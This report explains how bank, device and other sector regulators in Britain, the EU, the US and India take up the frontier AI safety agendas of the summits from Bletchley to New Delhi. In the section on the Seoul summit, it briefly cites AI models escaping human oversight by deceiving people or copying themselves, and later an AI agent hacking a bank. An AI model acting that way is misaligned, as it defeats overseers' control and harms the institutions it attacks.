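# How sector regulators take up the frontier AI safety agendas of international summits

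## What the AI summits asked for, and what sector regulators do

Since November 2023, governments and AI companies have met at international summits on artificial intelligence, first at Bletchley Park in England, then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The first summit dealt with the dangers of the most capable AI models. The governments there wanted states and developers to study those dangers together, test the models, be more open about them, and have policies in place before serious harm occurs. These requests make up the summit agenda.

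Sector regulators hold much of the power to change what firms do with AI. A sector regulator is a public authority with statutory powers over one industry, such as a bank supervisor, a medical device agency or a nuclear inspectorate. It can order a bank to repair its systems or keep an unsafe device off the market, which no summit can do. But no sector regulator signed a summit text, and each takes its tasks from its own statute. The summit agenda therefore reaches an industry only if the regulator takes it up, or if a government or legislature requires the regulator to do so.

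### Bletchley: shared evidence and separate policies

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the first text at the summit of 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government published it as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Its central term is frontier AI, which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The declaration also covers narrow systems whose capabilities could cause harm. Because the frontier changes as models improve, a model at the frontier in 2023 may be well behind it three years later. The declaration gives no list of models or computing-power threshold, so a supervisor cannot tell from the text alone whether a bank's software runs on frontier AI.

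The signatories worried that people would deliberately misuse such models and that developers would lose control of models that do not follow human intent. They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. Cybersecurity is the worry closest to finance, but the declaration does not mention banks. It lists areas of daily life where people already use AI, including housing, transport, health and justice, but not finance.

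The agenda has two items. The first is for governments to identify risks of common concern and build "a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of them. The second is for them to work on "building respective risk-based policies across our countries". It also covers transparency by developers, ways of measuring what models can do, tools for safety testing, and expertise inside government. Under this second item, the signatories cooperate while "recognising our approaches may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

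That clause made agreement possible between countries with very different legal systems, but it also makes non-compliance very hard to define. One government could pass a statute on frontier models, another could leave everything to existing regulators, and both could claim to be carrying out the second item. A sector regulator can likewise cite its own "applicable legal framework" as the reason for doing a great deal or for doing nothing new.

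The signatories gave developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, to be met through testing and evaluation. On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China discussed testing separately. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the leaders of ten countries and the EU met with companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and recognised the importance of bringing governments and developers together.

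### Seoul: company promises and a plan for thresholds

The summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024 came closest to putting the agenda in a form regulators could apply. It produced company promises and three government texts, which the Australian government collected in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

Sixteen companies made the promises, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. AGORA's archive copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out a procedure. A company first assesses the risks of a frontier model across its life, including before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds in advance at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company takes adequate countermeasures, and explains how it will keep the risk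 below them. It also states what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If no countermeasure is enough, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company was to publish a safety framework describing all this before the next summit. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

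The commitments are voluntary, and the companies set their own thresholds, taking advice from their home governments only "as appropriate". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers and found commitments so vague that a reader could hardly predict what a company would do or check whether it had complied. A company that adopted every best practice found among its peers would have scored 54 percent, compared with a median of about 18 percent. The frameworks would have been a poor substitute for a regulator's own checks.

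Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also said they would work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without countermeasures, and aim to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The UK government presented this as the first agreement among countries to develop shared thresholds in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The ministers described two kinds of dangerous capability: meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, and a model's ability or tendency to escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

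Bank supervisors and aviation authorities have no mandate to manage either risk. The Seoul texts mention finance only alongside manufacturing and logistics, as an industry in which the ministers intended to support the adoption of AI. The texts come closest to mentioning regulators in the leaders' declaration, where the leaders support creating or expanding AI safety institutes (government bodies that test frontier models) and other institutions "including supervisory bodies".

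### Paris and New Delhi: from safety to investment and inclusion

The statement from the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, in the copy that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, sets no thresholds and does not use the word "frontier". Its priorities are access to AI, openness, innovation, jobs, environmental sustainability and international cooperation. Safety takes up most of one paragraph, in which the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments, and promised further work on information integrity and transparency. The change was deliberate, since a week before the meeting the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) described the summit's scope as broader than that of the two earlier summits, with trust in AI as one of five topics.

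The New Delhi summit went further in the same direction. Its declaration of February 2026 contains neither "frontier" nor "safety" (Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026). In a short passage on security and trust, the participants recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The rest concerns access to computing resources, economic growth, science, skills and energy efficiency. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the earlier summits as focused on frontier risks and safeguards, and India as having "widened the lens" to development. Investment had also become more prominent by then. The headline of Nolan's *Fortune* report, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), paired the declaration with "a $200 billion boost".

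The list of signatories changed along with the content.

| Summit | Text | Endorsed by | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | None among the leading AI powers |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | China |
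| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, on the embassy's list | None among the leading AI powers |

Chinese officials attended the Seoul summit, but China did not join the ministerial agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). That agreement named severe risks more exactly than any other summit text. In Paris, the United States and the United Kingdom, the host of the first summit, refused to sign, according to Business Standard (2025). All three countries endorsed the New Delhi text, and the number of endorsers later grew to 91 by the count in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. It has the most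 endorsers of any summit text but contains no request about frontier risk.

This can be read as a retreat from safety or simply as new hosts adding new subjects. The Paris signatories endorsed the earlier work, and nobody withdrew from Bletchley. Either way, a regulator looking for guidance on frontier models in March 2026 would have found none in the latest summit text and would have had to go back to 2023 and 2024. Financial authorities turned to frontier models in April 2026, two months after New Delhi, when summit participants had largely stopped asking for action on them.

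### Geneva next, and a revival outside the series

Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, at the Palexpo centre in Geneva. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028.

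Swiss politicians disagree about how much weight the 2027 AI summit in Geneva should give to risks. Members of all six groups in the lower house of parliament have called on the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the summit and to work towards results that others can verify, as Swissinfo reported in *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. Minister Albert Rösti wants to present Switzerland as a place for research and innovation and to keep regulation minimal.

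Meanwhile, other international meetings have taken up safety again. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought governments and developers together in support of a Paris Call. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the developers undertook to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models, and the signatories supported independent evaluation and better incident reporting, but the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Two weeks later, the United Nations and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a common framework for managing AI risks, with credible independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral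 framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

The Bridgetown meeting produced a political call but no agreement, and the Berliner Zeitung, in *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said at the meeting that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in her country. In a video message to the meeting, described in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, Macron argued that developers should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call as a condition of access to markets. Such conditions need someone with the legal power to enforce them, which neither a summit nor its communiqué provides.

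None of the texts from the four summits is legally binding. The Bletchley and Seoul government texts are political declarations, the company commitments are explicitly voluntary, the European Commission treated the Paris statement as a "non-binding instrument", and the platforms and principles in the New Delhi text are voluntary. The requests in all of them are addressed to governments and developers. A bank that uses a frontier model for customer service is neither, and the bank's supervisor, if it learns of the agenda at all, learns of it from the same documents as everyone else.

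### What a sector regulator is for

A sector regulator works under a statute that sets out what it must protect (its objectives) and what it may do to protect it (its powers). The US Food and Drug Administration must have reasonable assurance that a medical device is safe and effective. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, has a general objective to promote the safety and soundness of those firms. No objective of this sort mentions AI. An official who wants to spend staff time on frontier models has to show how the models could make a bank fail or a device injure a patient, and a firm can go to court if the regulator exceeds its powers.

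The regulatory perimeter is the legal limit on which firms and activities a regulator may supervise. British law treats taking deposits as a regulated activity, for which a firm needs permission, but does not treat training a language model as one. A bank supervisor can therefore question a bank closely about how it uses a model but may still have no authority over the company that built it.

Inside the perimeter, a regulator's tools differ in force and speed. Rules are binding, and the regulator can fine firms that break them. Many rules on governance and risk are technology-neutral, meaning that they set duties and outcomes for firms whatever technology they use. For example, a duty to control outsourcing risk already covers a contract for an AI model, even if the rule doesn't mention AI. A supervisory expectation describes what a regulator looks for in firms but is not binding by itself.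 In 2021, the US federal banking agencies wrote into their regulations that supervisory guidance lacks the force of law. But banks rarely ignore supervisory expectations, because a supervisor who finds that a bank has fallen short of one may conclude that the bank has also breached a binding rule on sound risk management, and may then require it to fix the shortcomings or hold more capital.

Frontier models change within months, but a new rule normally requires a public consultation and a cost-benefit analysis, and often takes a year or more. Supervisors can send chief executives a letter setting out expectations within days. A search for uptake of the summit agendas would miss most of what supervisors do if it covered only new rules.

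Financial supervision is further divided into prudential and conduct supervision. A prudential supervisor assesses whether a firm will survive, including whether it has enough capital and whether its systems can withstand a failure or an attack. A conduct supervisor is concerned with how the firm treats its customers and behaves in markets. If a bank lets a frontier model answer questions about mortgages and the model gives customers misleading advice, that is first a matter for the conduct supervisor. If criminals use a similar model to find a security flaw in a bank's payment software, the problem is more urgent for the prudential supervisor, even if the bank has bought no AI. Britain and Australia give the two tasks to separate authorities, while other countries combine or divide them differently. Two supervisors of the same bank can reasonably reach different views of the same model.

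These national authorities work together through international standard-setters such as the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. Members of these bodies agree on non-binding standards and implement them at home. The Bletchley signatories said repeatedly that they would work through "existing international fora". Finance has unusually well-developed forums, with permanent secretariats and routine follow-up that the summits lack.

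### Acting before harm and supervising firms in operation

The ministers in Seoul wanted "empirically grounded, proactive measures" against capabilities that could lead to severe risks. Proactive here means acting before harm occurs. The clearest example is testing a new model for dangerous capabilities before release, so that the developer can hold it back or add safeguards if the tests find any.

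Sector regulators also act before harm occurs. Bank supervisors require capital against losses that have not happened and run stress tests on hypothetical recessions. Medical device agencies, nuclear inspectorates and aviation authorities go further and require approval before a higher-risk device, a reactor or an aircraft type enters service. The summit agenda, however, concerns examining the model itself, at the developer, before anyone can use it. Sector regulators examine firms and products, and they consider a model only once a bank wants to use it, a manufacturer builds it into a device, or an attacker uses it against either of them. A bank supervisor may insist that a bank test a model thoroughly before it serves any customers, but by then the model has been on sale for months.

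Whether a sector regulator should try to act earlier than that is disputed. If a new model can find weaknesses in software that hundreds of banks share, supervising each bank after release may come too late for all of them. But the Seoul ministers acknowledged a need for "more empirical data" on certain risks, and a regulator that has to justify the costs of a rule finds it hard to do so for a harm that nobody has yet seen. The regulator may also lack the staff to judge a laboratory's tests, and may have no legal power to delay a release. The case for acting early largely depends on how fast the harm would spread and whether firms could repair it afterwards, which differs between a payment system and a hospital scanner.

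### Four observable steps of uptake

Under the Bletchley text, each country chooses its own approach, so compliance is a poor measure of what regulators have done. Uptake is what a regulator does with the agenda, and one can observe it in four steps.

1. The regulator names frontier AI. It refers in a public document to frontier models, to the most capable general-purpose models under another name, or to a particular model of that class. A speech about "AI" or "machine learning" in general does not count, since banks have used statistical models for credit decisions for decades.
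2. The regulator analyses the risks of such models for its own objective. It might publish an assessment, run a scenario, or survey firms about their exposure. A sentence of concern in an annual report is naming, without analysis.
3. The regulator changes what it asks of firms, by a new rule, a new expectation, or a specific request such as a deadline for repairing vulnerable software. A statement that the existing rules already apply may well be correct, but it leaves the firms' duties where they were.
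4. The regulator seeks action from developers. It asks them for information, access, tests or a delay, or asks the legislature for the power to demand these things.

The first two steps correspond roughly to Bletchley's item on shared evidence, and the third to its item on risk-based policies. The fourth reaches the parties to which the signatories gave the strongest responsibility. Regulators need not take the steps in order. An authority in a hurry might call a developer before publishing any analysis. Some of what regulators do in private never becomes visible, so the public record tends to understate uptake.

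The steps show how far a regulator has gone, but regulators can also differ in how they respond to the agenda. A regulator adopts the agenda when it takes it over as the summits set it, for instance by asking for tests of dangerous capabilities before release. It adapts the agenda when it changes it to fit its own task, as when a bank supervisor responds to the worry about cyber capabilities by demanding that banks repair their software faster. It neglects the agenda when it does not act on it. Neglect can be a considered choice if the regulator has looked at frontier models and found that its present rules cover them. In that case, the second step will usually have left a trace, though the third has not. The steps also don't show why a regulator acted, since a supervisor frightened by a cyber attack could take all four without having read the Bletchley Declaration.

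## How governments pass the agenda to regulators through instructions and law

A minister who has signed a summit text can write to sector regulators and ask them to act on it under their existing powers, which takes a few months. A law takes longer, but it can give regulators new tasks or put duties directly on AI developers. Britain has so far relied on letters, and the European Union on a law. The United States used a presidential order until a new president revoked it. In India, the central bank asked a committee to design a framework for the financial sector.

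### Britain leaves AI to its existing regulators

On 29 March 2023, seven months before it hosted the Bletchley summit, the British government published a White Paper (a formal statement of proposed policy) that left AI to existing regulators, each applying five common principles in its own sector. The law firm Hogan Lovells contrasted this with the EU's plan for one AI law across all sectors. The first four principles are that AI systems should be safe and secure, open enough for people to understand them, and fair, and that someone should be accountable for them. The fifth, contestability and redress, means that people can challenge a harmful AI decision and have it put right.

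After a public consultation, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) confirmed the approach in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), which rejected blanket rules that would apply to AI technologies however people use them. Regulating AI by how it is used works well for a credit-scoring tool, which has one purpose and an obvious regulator, but badly for a frontier model, which has no single purpose and whose developer may not know what it can do until someone tests it.

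DSIT recognised the difficulty and divided the work. Sector regulators would deal with uses of AI. The new AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, would test the most powerful models before and after release, with the voluntary cooperation that developers had promised at Bletchley. Parliament might later impose binding duties on the few companies that develop "highly capable general-purpose AI", the department's term for roughly what the summit called frontier AI. A ministerial statement of 6 February 2024 presented the Bletchley Declaration and the White Paper as parts of one plan (Parallel Parliament, 2024), but the work on frontier models went mainly to the institute.

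Regulators had no legal obligation to follow the five principles either. Many people who answered the consultation saw benefits in a statutory duty on regulators, but the government kept the principles out of statute for flexibility and promised to review that choice.

### Thirteen regulators reply

At the start of February 2024, ministers asked thirteen regulators in writing to publish their approaches to AI by 30 April. According to DSIT, each regulator was to report what it was doing in line with the White Paper, analyse the AI risks in its sector, compare its skills with what it needed, and set out its plans for the next twelve months. None of these four items mentioned frontier models or the summit. The regulators could decide the form and substance of their replies. The government also announced £10 million to build up regulators' expertise, or less than £800,000 each if split equally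 among the thirteen.

All thirteen replies appear on the UK government's page *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* (2024), dated 1 May. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) noted that the regulators' engagement varied widely. Seven replies cover the sectors most relevant to a comparison with finance.

| Regulator | What the reply deals with | What it promises, or what was planned |
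|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, including the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) | AI in banks, insurers and market infrastructure, including large language models; mentions neither frontier AI nor the summits | A third survey of firms, an analysis of risks to financial stability, possibly an AI Consortium with industry |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Firms' use of AI and its effect on customers and markets; cites the 2023 AI Safety Summit | The same survey, closer study of how firms deploy AI, more international work |
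| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | AI used as a medical device | Applying the 2002 device regulations across a product's whole life |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) | AI under nuclear safety law that sets goals and leaves the means to operators | Further work with industry and with foreign nuclear regulators |
| Ofgem (energy) | AI in gas and electricity, with work only just beginning | An AI strategy, planned for later in 2024 |
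| Ofcom (communications) | AI as part of its general Plan of Work for 2024/25 | The projects in that plan |
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, data protection) | AI that processes personal data | Reports on AI recruitment tools, and audits covering AI in education and youth prisons |

This report takes the MHRA's position from techUK's *MHRA publishes its strategic approach to artificial intelligence* (2024), the ICO's plans from the law firm Pinsent Masons, and the form of Ofcom's reply from Wiggin's *Regulators publish updates on strategic approaches to AI*. Mondaq's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) described Ofgem as less advanced than others. These accounts concentrate on existing law and sector projects, and they give too little detail to show whether the regulators outside finance mentioned the summits. The two financial replies can be judged directly from their text.

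The Bank's deputy governors for prudential regulation and financial stability, Woods and Breeden (2024), described their approach as technology-agnostic, the Bank's term for technology-neutral rules, and added that this "does not mean technology-blind". They reported that many firms were experimenting with large language models, mostly for low-risk tasks such as searching for information. They also said that wider use of AI could lead firms to act alike in a crisis, increase cyber risk and make firms more interconnected. Their risk analysis covers AI and machine learning in general. Large language models include small and old models as well as frontier ones, so the reply does not take even the first step of uptake, which is to name frontier AI.

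The Bank was also selective about the government's principles. Woods and Breeden considered fairness more relevant to the FCA, which protects consumers. They also placed contestability and redress with consumer-facing regulators, and wrote that the Bank and the PRA had taken no action on that principle. Since the Bank set aside part of its own government's request because it lay outside the Bank's objectives, it was unlikely to act on parts of an international summit declaration that also lay outside them.

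The FCA's *AI Update* shows the influence of the Bletchley AI Safety Summit most clearly. The FCA wrote that it had "further prioritised" its international engagement on AI given recent developments, and listed the summit first among them, ahead of work by the G7. In practice this meant more work with bodies such as the International Organization of Securities Commissions, which sets standards for securities markets. The FCA asked nothing new of firms and held that its existing framework already covered their use of AI, though it might consider changes if needed.

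Ministers had asked about AI in each sector and regulators answered that question, so it would be unfair to call these replies a refusal of the summit agenda. A letter that leaves out frontier models is a poor way to pass on an agenda about them. The trade body techUK called the plans a litmus test of whether the government could deliver its approach to regulation, and the plans did show that regulators would respond to a non-binding letter on time.

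### The request of January 2026

The Labour government sent the second round of letters on 28 January 2026. In *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, Kendall and Kyle (2026), the ministers for technology and business, began by naming economic growth as a top priority. They asked each regulator to publish a plan by May 2026 for enabling safe innovation with AI. They suggested steps including guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, approval procedures that accommodate products updated after approval, access to anonymised or synthetic data, and sandboxes, in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision. Each regulator was also to report annually on how it had enabled "innovation and growth driven by AI", using transparent metrics and identifying barriers to remove.

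The ministers repeatedly used the word "safe" and argued that adoption of AI depends on citizens' confidence in its safety. The earlier request was for regulators to analyse AI risks in their sectors and say what they were doing about them. The new request included neither this nor an annual report on harm prevented or risks found.

The list of recipients changed too. DSIT's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026) names 19 regulators in sectors where the department sees the most potential for AI. Ten of the thirteen from 2024 remain, counting the PRA as the Bank's successor, but the ONR, Ofcom and the Equality and Human Rights Commission were dropped. The nine additions include the Civil Aviation Authority, the Pensions Regulator, the water regulator Ofwat and Natural England. The removal of the ONR, the nuclear regulator, suggests that the government did not choose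 recipients by the severity of potential harm. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a ministerial answer in Parliament, Narayan (2026) said that the letters marked the anniversary of the government's AI Action Plan and that the regulators' plans were to include ambitious goals for adoption.

The government's emphasis had moved further towards innovation, which it already favoured. The 2023 White Paper had "pro-innovation" in its title, and the government had never asked sector regulators to assess frontier models. In its second request, the government no longer asked regulators a general question about AI risks in their sectors. Without that question, a regulator that wanted to spend money on frontier risk had to justify the spending entirely from its own objectives.

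Growth also has a basis in law at the Bank, whose PRA has a secondary objective to facilitate the competitiveness and growth of the British economy, particularly its financial sector. Ministers who ask the PRA for growth can point to that objective. No equivalent objective mentions frontier AI, so the Bank can address it only as a threat to the safety of firms or the stability of the financial system.

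### The Bank's answer of 1 April

The introduction to *The Bank and the PRA’s response to HMT, DSIT and DBT* (Breeden and Woods, 2026) records that the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, joined in the request to the Bank. That request was a little looser than the published template. It asked the Bank and the PRA to agree a suitable timeline for a plan in the first half of 2026, without insisting on May.

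In their reply, Breeden and Woods (2026) described years of existing work and added plans for the year. These were a fourth survey of AI use, a report from the AI Consortium they had since set up, more meetings with firms, and further work on model risk management, the rules for validating and monitoring the models banks rely on. They agreed to report annually through the PRA's ordinary business plan and annual report. They had also asked banks and insurers what was holding them back. Most participants saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules, and most saw no case for a sandbox at the Bank because the FCA already ran suitable schemes. The Bank therefore did not offer one, although the ministers had suggested it.

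Only one sentence in the four-page letter concerns frontier AI. In it, the Bank promised to keep working with the AI Security Institute on how "frontier AI agents", meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, might threaten financial stability. Ministers had not asked for this. Breeden and Woods also wrote that they were reviewing whether "further action or guardrails" might be needed as the technology advanced. Unlike the 2024 reply, the letter mentioned frontier AI, but it did not change what the Bank asked of firms.

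On the same day, the Bank also replied to the Treasury Committee, which scrutinises financial policy in the House of Commons. The committee had reported in January on whether financial regulators were doing enough about AI. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), the deputy governor rejected the committee's description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see". Ministers wanted fewer barriers to AI while members of Parliament wanted more action on its risks, and the Bank told both that its present programme was sufficient. The Bank's independence limited what either group could obtain by writing to it. It also protected the Bank's work on frontier agents, which a plan based only on the ministers' template would have left out.

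### The frontier AI bill that has not come

The British government has said since 2024 that letters will not be enough. In its response to the consultation, the then-Conservative government expected every country to need some mandatory measures eventually, and made a case for binding requirements on the few developers of the most capable models. It said it would legislate once it was confident that this was the right thing to do. In its first King's Speech, which sets out plans for new laws, the Labour government that took office in July 2024 went further and said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models.

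By September 2026, the government had introduced no such bill, and its *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September listed none. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single AI regulator, which would be a much larger change than duties for a handful of developers. Lord Holmes of Richmond had introduced a similar private member's bill in November 2023. According to Hogan Lovells, it would have put the principles into statute and created a central AI Authority. The bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election.

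Supporters of a separate law for frontier models can argue that the developers usually fall outside the regulatory perimeter. It would also be wasteful for every sector regulator to test the same model, even if they all had the staff. Firms cannot easily check the models themselves. Respondents to a consultation that the Bank and the FCA began in 2022 said that AI suppliers did not always provide enough information for firms to govern the products properly, and that some firms lacked the expertise to check them. A legal duty on developers to test models and disclose the results would make existing sector rules easier to follow. The voluntary safety frameworks promised in Seoul are a weak substitute because they turned out to be so vague.

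The government argued for delay because acting before it understood the risks could fix the wrong measures in law and leave it unable to adapt. That was reasonable in early 2024, when the institute had only just begun testing. The argument is much weaker after two more years of tests, although the models have also changed a great deal. Defining AI is a more lasting problem. Most respondents to the financial consultation opposed a legal definition because it could soon be out of date, cover too much or too little, and encourage firms to arrange their business around it. A definition of frontier AI has the same weaknesses. A separate law could also give banks two authorities with overlapping demands, and many of the developers it would bind are based abroad.

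These objections are more about how to write the law than whether to have one. A narrow duty to test, disclose and report incidents would leave sector regulators in charge of how AI is used in their sectors, and DSIT itself held that the two could coexist. The case for a single regulator of all AI is weaker, because it would have to learn what bank supervisors already know about banks and what device agencies already know about devices.

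### The European Union divides models from uses

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation 2024/1689, writes this division into binding law. One part puts duties on the providers of general-purpose models, regardless of how customers use them. Another regulates particular uses of AI that could seriously affect people, whichever model they rely on. The first is close to capability-based assessment, which judges a model by what it can do, and the second to use-based assessment, which judges a system by its task and the consequences of failure.

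| | General-purpose models | Credit scoring, and life and health insurance pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | The provider of the model | The provider of the AI system and the bank or insurer that uses it |
| Main provisions | Articles 51 to 56 | Article 6 and Annex III, point 5; Articles 8 to 15, 26 and 27 |
| Who enforces them | The European Commission, through its AI Office (Article 88) | As a rule, the national financial supervisor (Article 74(6)) |
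| When they apply | Duties from 2 August 2025, Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027, delayed from 2 August 2026 |

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the models, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took a total of more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations such as additions or multiplications). A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding this threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

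Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them (including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The Bletchley and Seoul texts call for much of this too, but under the EU rules the Commission can fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, require a provider to restrict or withdraw it, but bank supervisors in the EU gain none of these powers.

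The EU AI Act gives financial supervisors oversight of two uses of AI. Annex III classes as high-risk the systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those for detecting fraud, and the systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Such systems need risk management, suitable data, records, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and security. When a supervised financial institution provides or uses such a system in direct connection with its financial services, Article 74(6) gives market surveillance to the national authority that already supervises the institution under EU financial law. A member state may choose another authority if it ensures coordination. The Act also lets banks meet some of the requirements through the internal governance rules they already follow, to avoid duplicate paperwork.

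If a bank builds a credit-scoring system on a frontier model, the model's developer answers to the Commission for the model. The bank can become the legal provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, because it has given a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, and must then answer to its financial supervisor for that system. If the supervisor cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office for help under Article 75. The Office must obtain the information and pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days. The supervisor can therefore get information from the developer indirectly, but only when it is investigating a high-risk system.

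That route does not address the danger closest to the cybersecurity concerns raised at Bletchley. If criminals use a frontier model to attack a bank, the bank has not deployed the model, so there is no high-risk use. The risk falls under the model provider's duties, which the Commission enforces, and the bank's digital resilience duties, which its supervisor enforces under a separate EU regulation. The Act does not require the supervisor to assess the model.

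The timetable widens the gap between the Act's duties on model providers and its duties on high-risk uses. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, a week before the high-risk duties were due to apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including the two financial ones, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The duties on model providers, which are closest to the summit agenda, therefore apply before the financial supervisors' part does. Until December 2027, those supervisors oversee credit scoring and insurance pricing under older financial law.

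### Presidential policy in the United States

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It combined duties for developers with instructions to agencies. It used the Defense Production Act to direct the Commerce Department to make companies developing the most powerful models report on their work, including the results of their safety tests. Until the department set its own threshold, this requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold the EU later set. A lower threshold applied to models trained mainly on biological data.

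Biden's order directed the Treasury to publish a report within 150 days on how financial institutions could manage cybersecurity risks specific to AI, and the Treasury did so in March 2024. The order only encouraged independent agencies, which include the main bank and securities regulators, to consider using their full powers against fraud, discrimination and other risks from AI, including risks to financial stability. This could include writing rules, or clarifying how existing rules apply and what checks firms should make on AI they buy from others. The order also encouraged the directors of the consumer finance and housing finance agencies to have lenders examine their models for bias. It used this softer language because independent agencies traditionally stood outside the president's direct command.

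President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he directed officials to review all actions taken under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered American leadership in AI. The revocation removed the presidential request that financial regulators consider AI's risks to stability, and the basis for requiring developers to report to the government. It did not repeal any banking law or withdraw the Treasury's report. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 named the Securities and Exchange Commission as an agency that could run AI sandboxes, and British ministers later made a similar suggestion to their regulators.

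In February 2025, Trump claimed more control over independent agencies, including the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks but not its monetary policy. This gave the White House a stronger claim to instruct financial regulators on frontier AI than Biden had asserted, at a time when it wanted less AI regulation.

Frontier risk returned to presidential policy on 29 September 2026, when Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. The developers made commitments about their own management, and the reported terms place no obligations on financial regulators. A bank supervisor might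 find the auditors' findings useful, but the accord as reported gives it no right to see them.

In less than three years, American financial regulators were encouraged to consider AI's risks, then pressed to reduce obstacles to AI, and then left out of an accord. They kept their statutory powers throughout. Policy that needs only a president's signature can reach agencies sooner than a law like the EU's, but the next president can revoke it equally quickly.

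### India's central bank writes its own framework

India signed the Bletchley Declaration and hosted the New Delhi summit, but its main framework for AI in finance came from the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank and bank supervisor. The Reserve Bank set up an expert committee in December 2024 under Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. The *FREE-AI Committee Report* (Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of AI) appeared in August 2025, six months before the summit.

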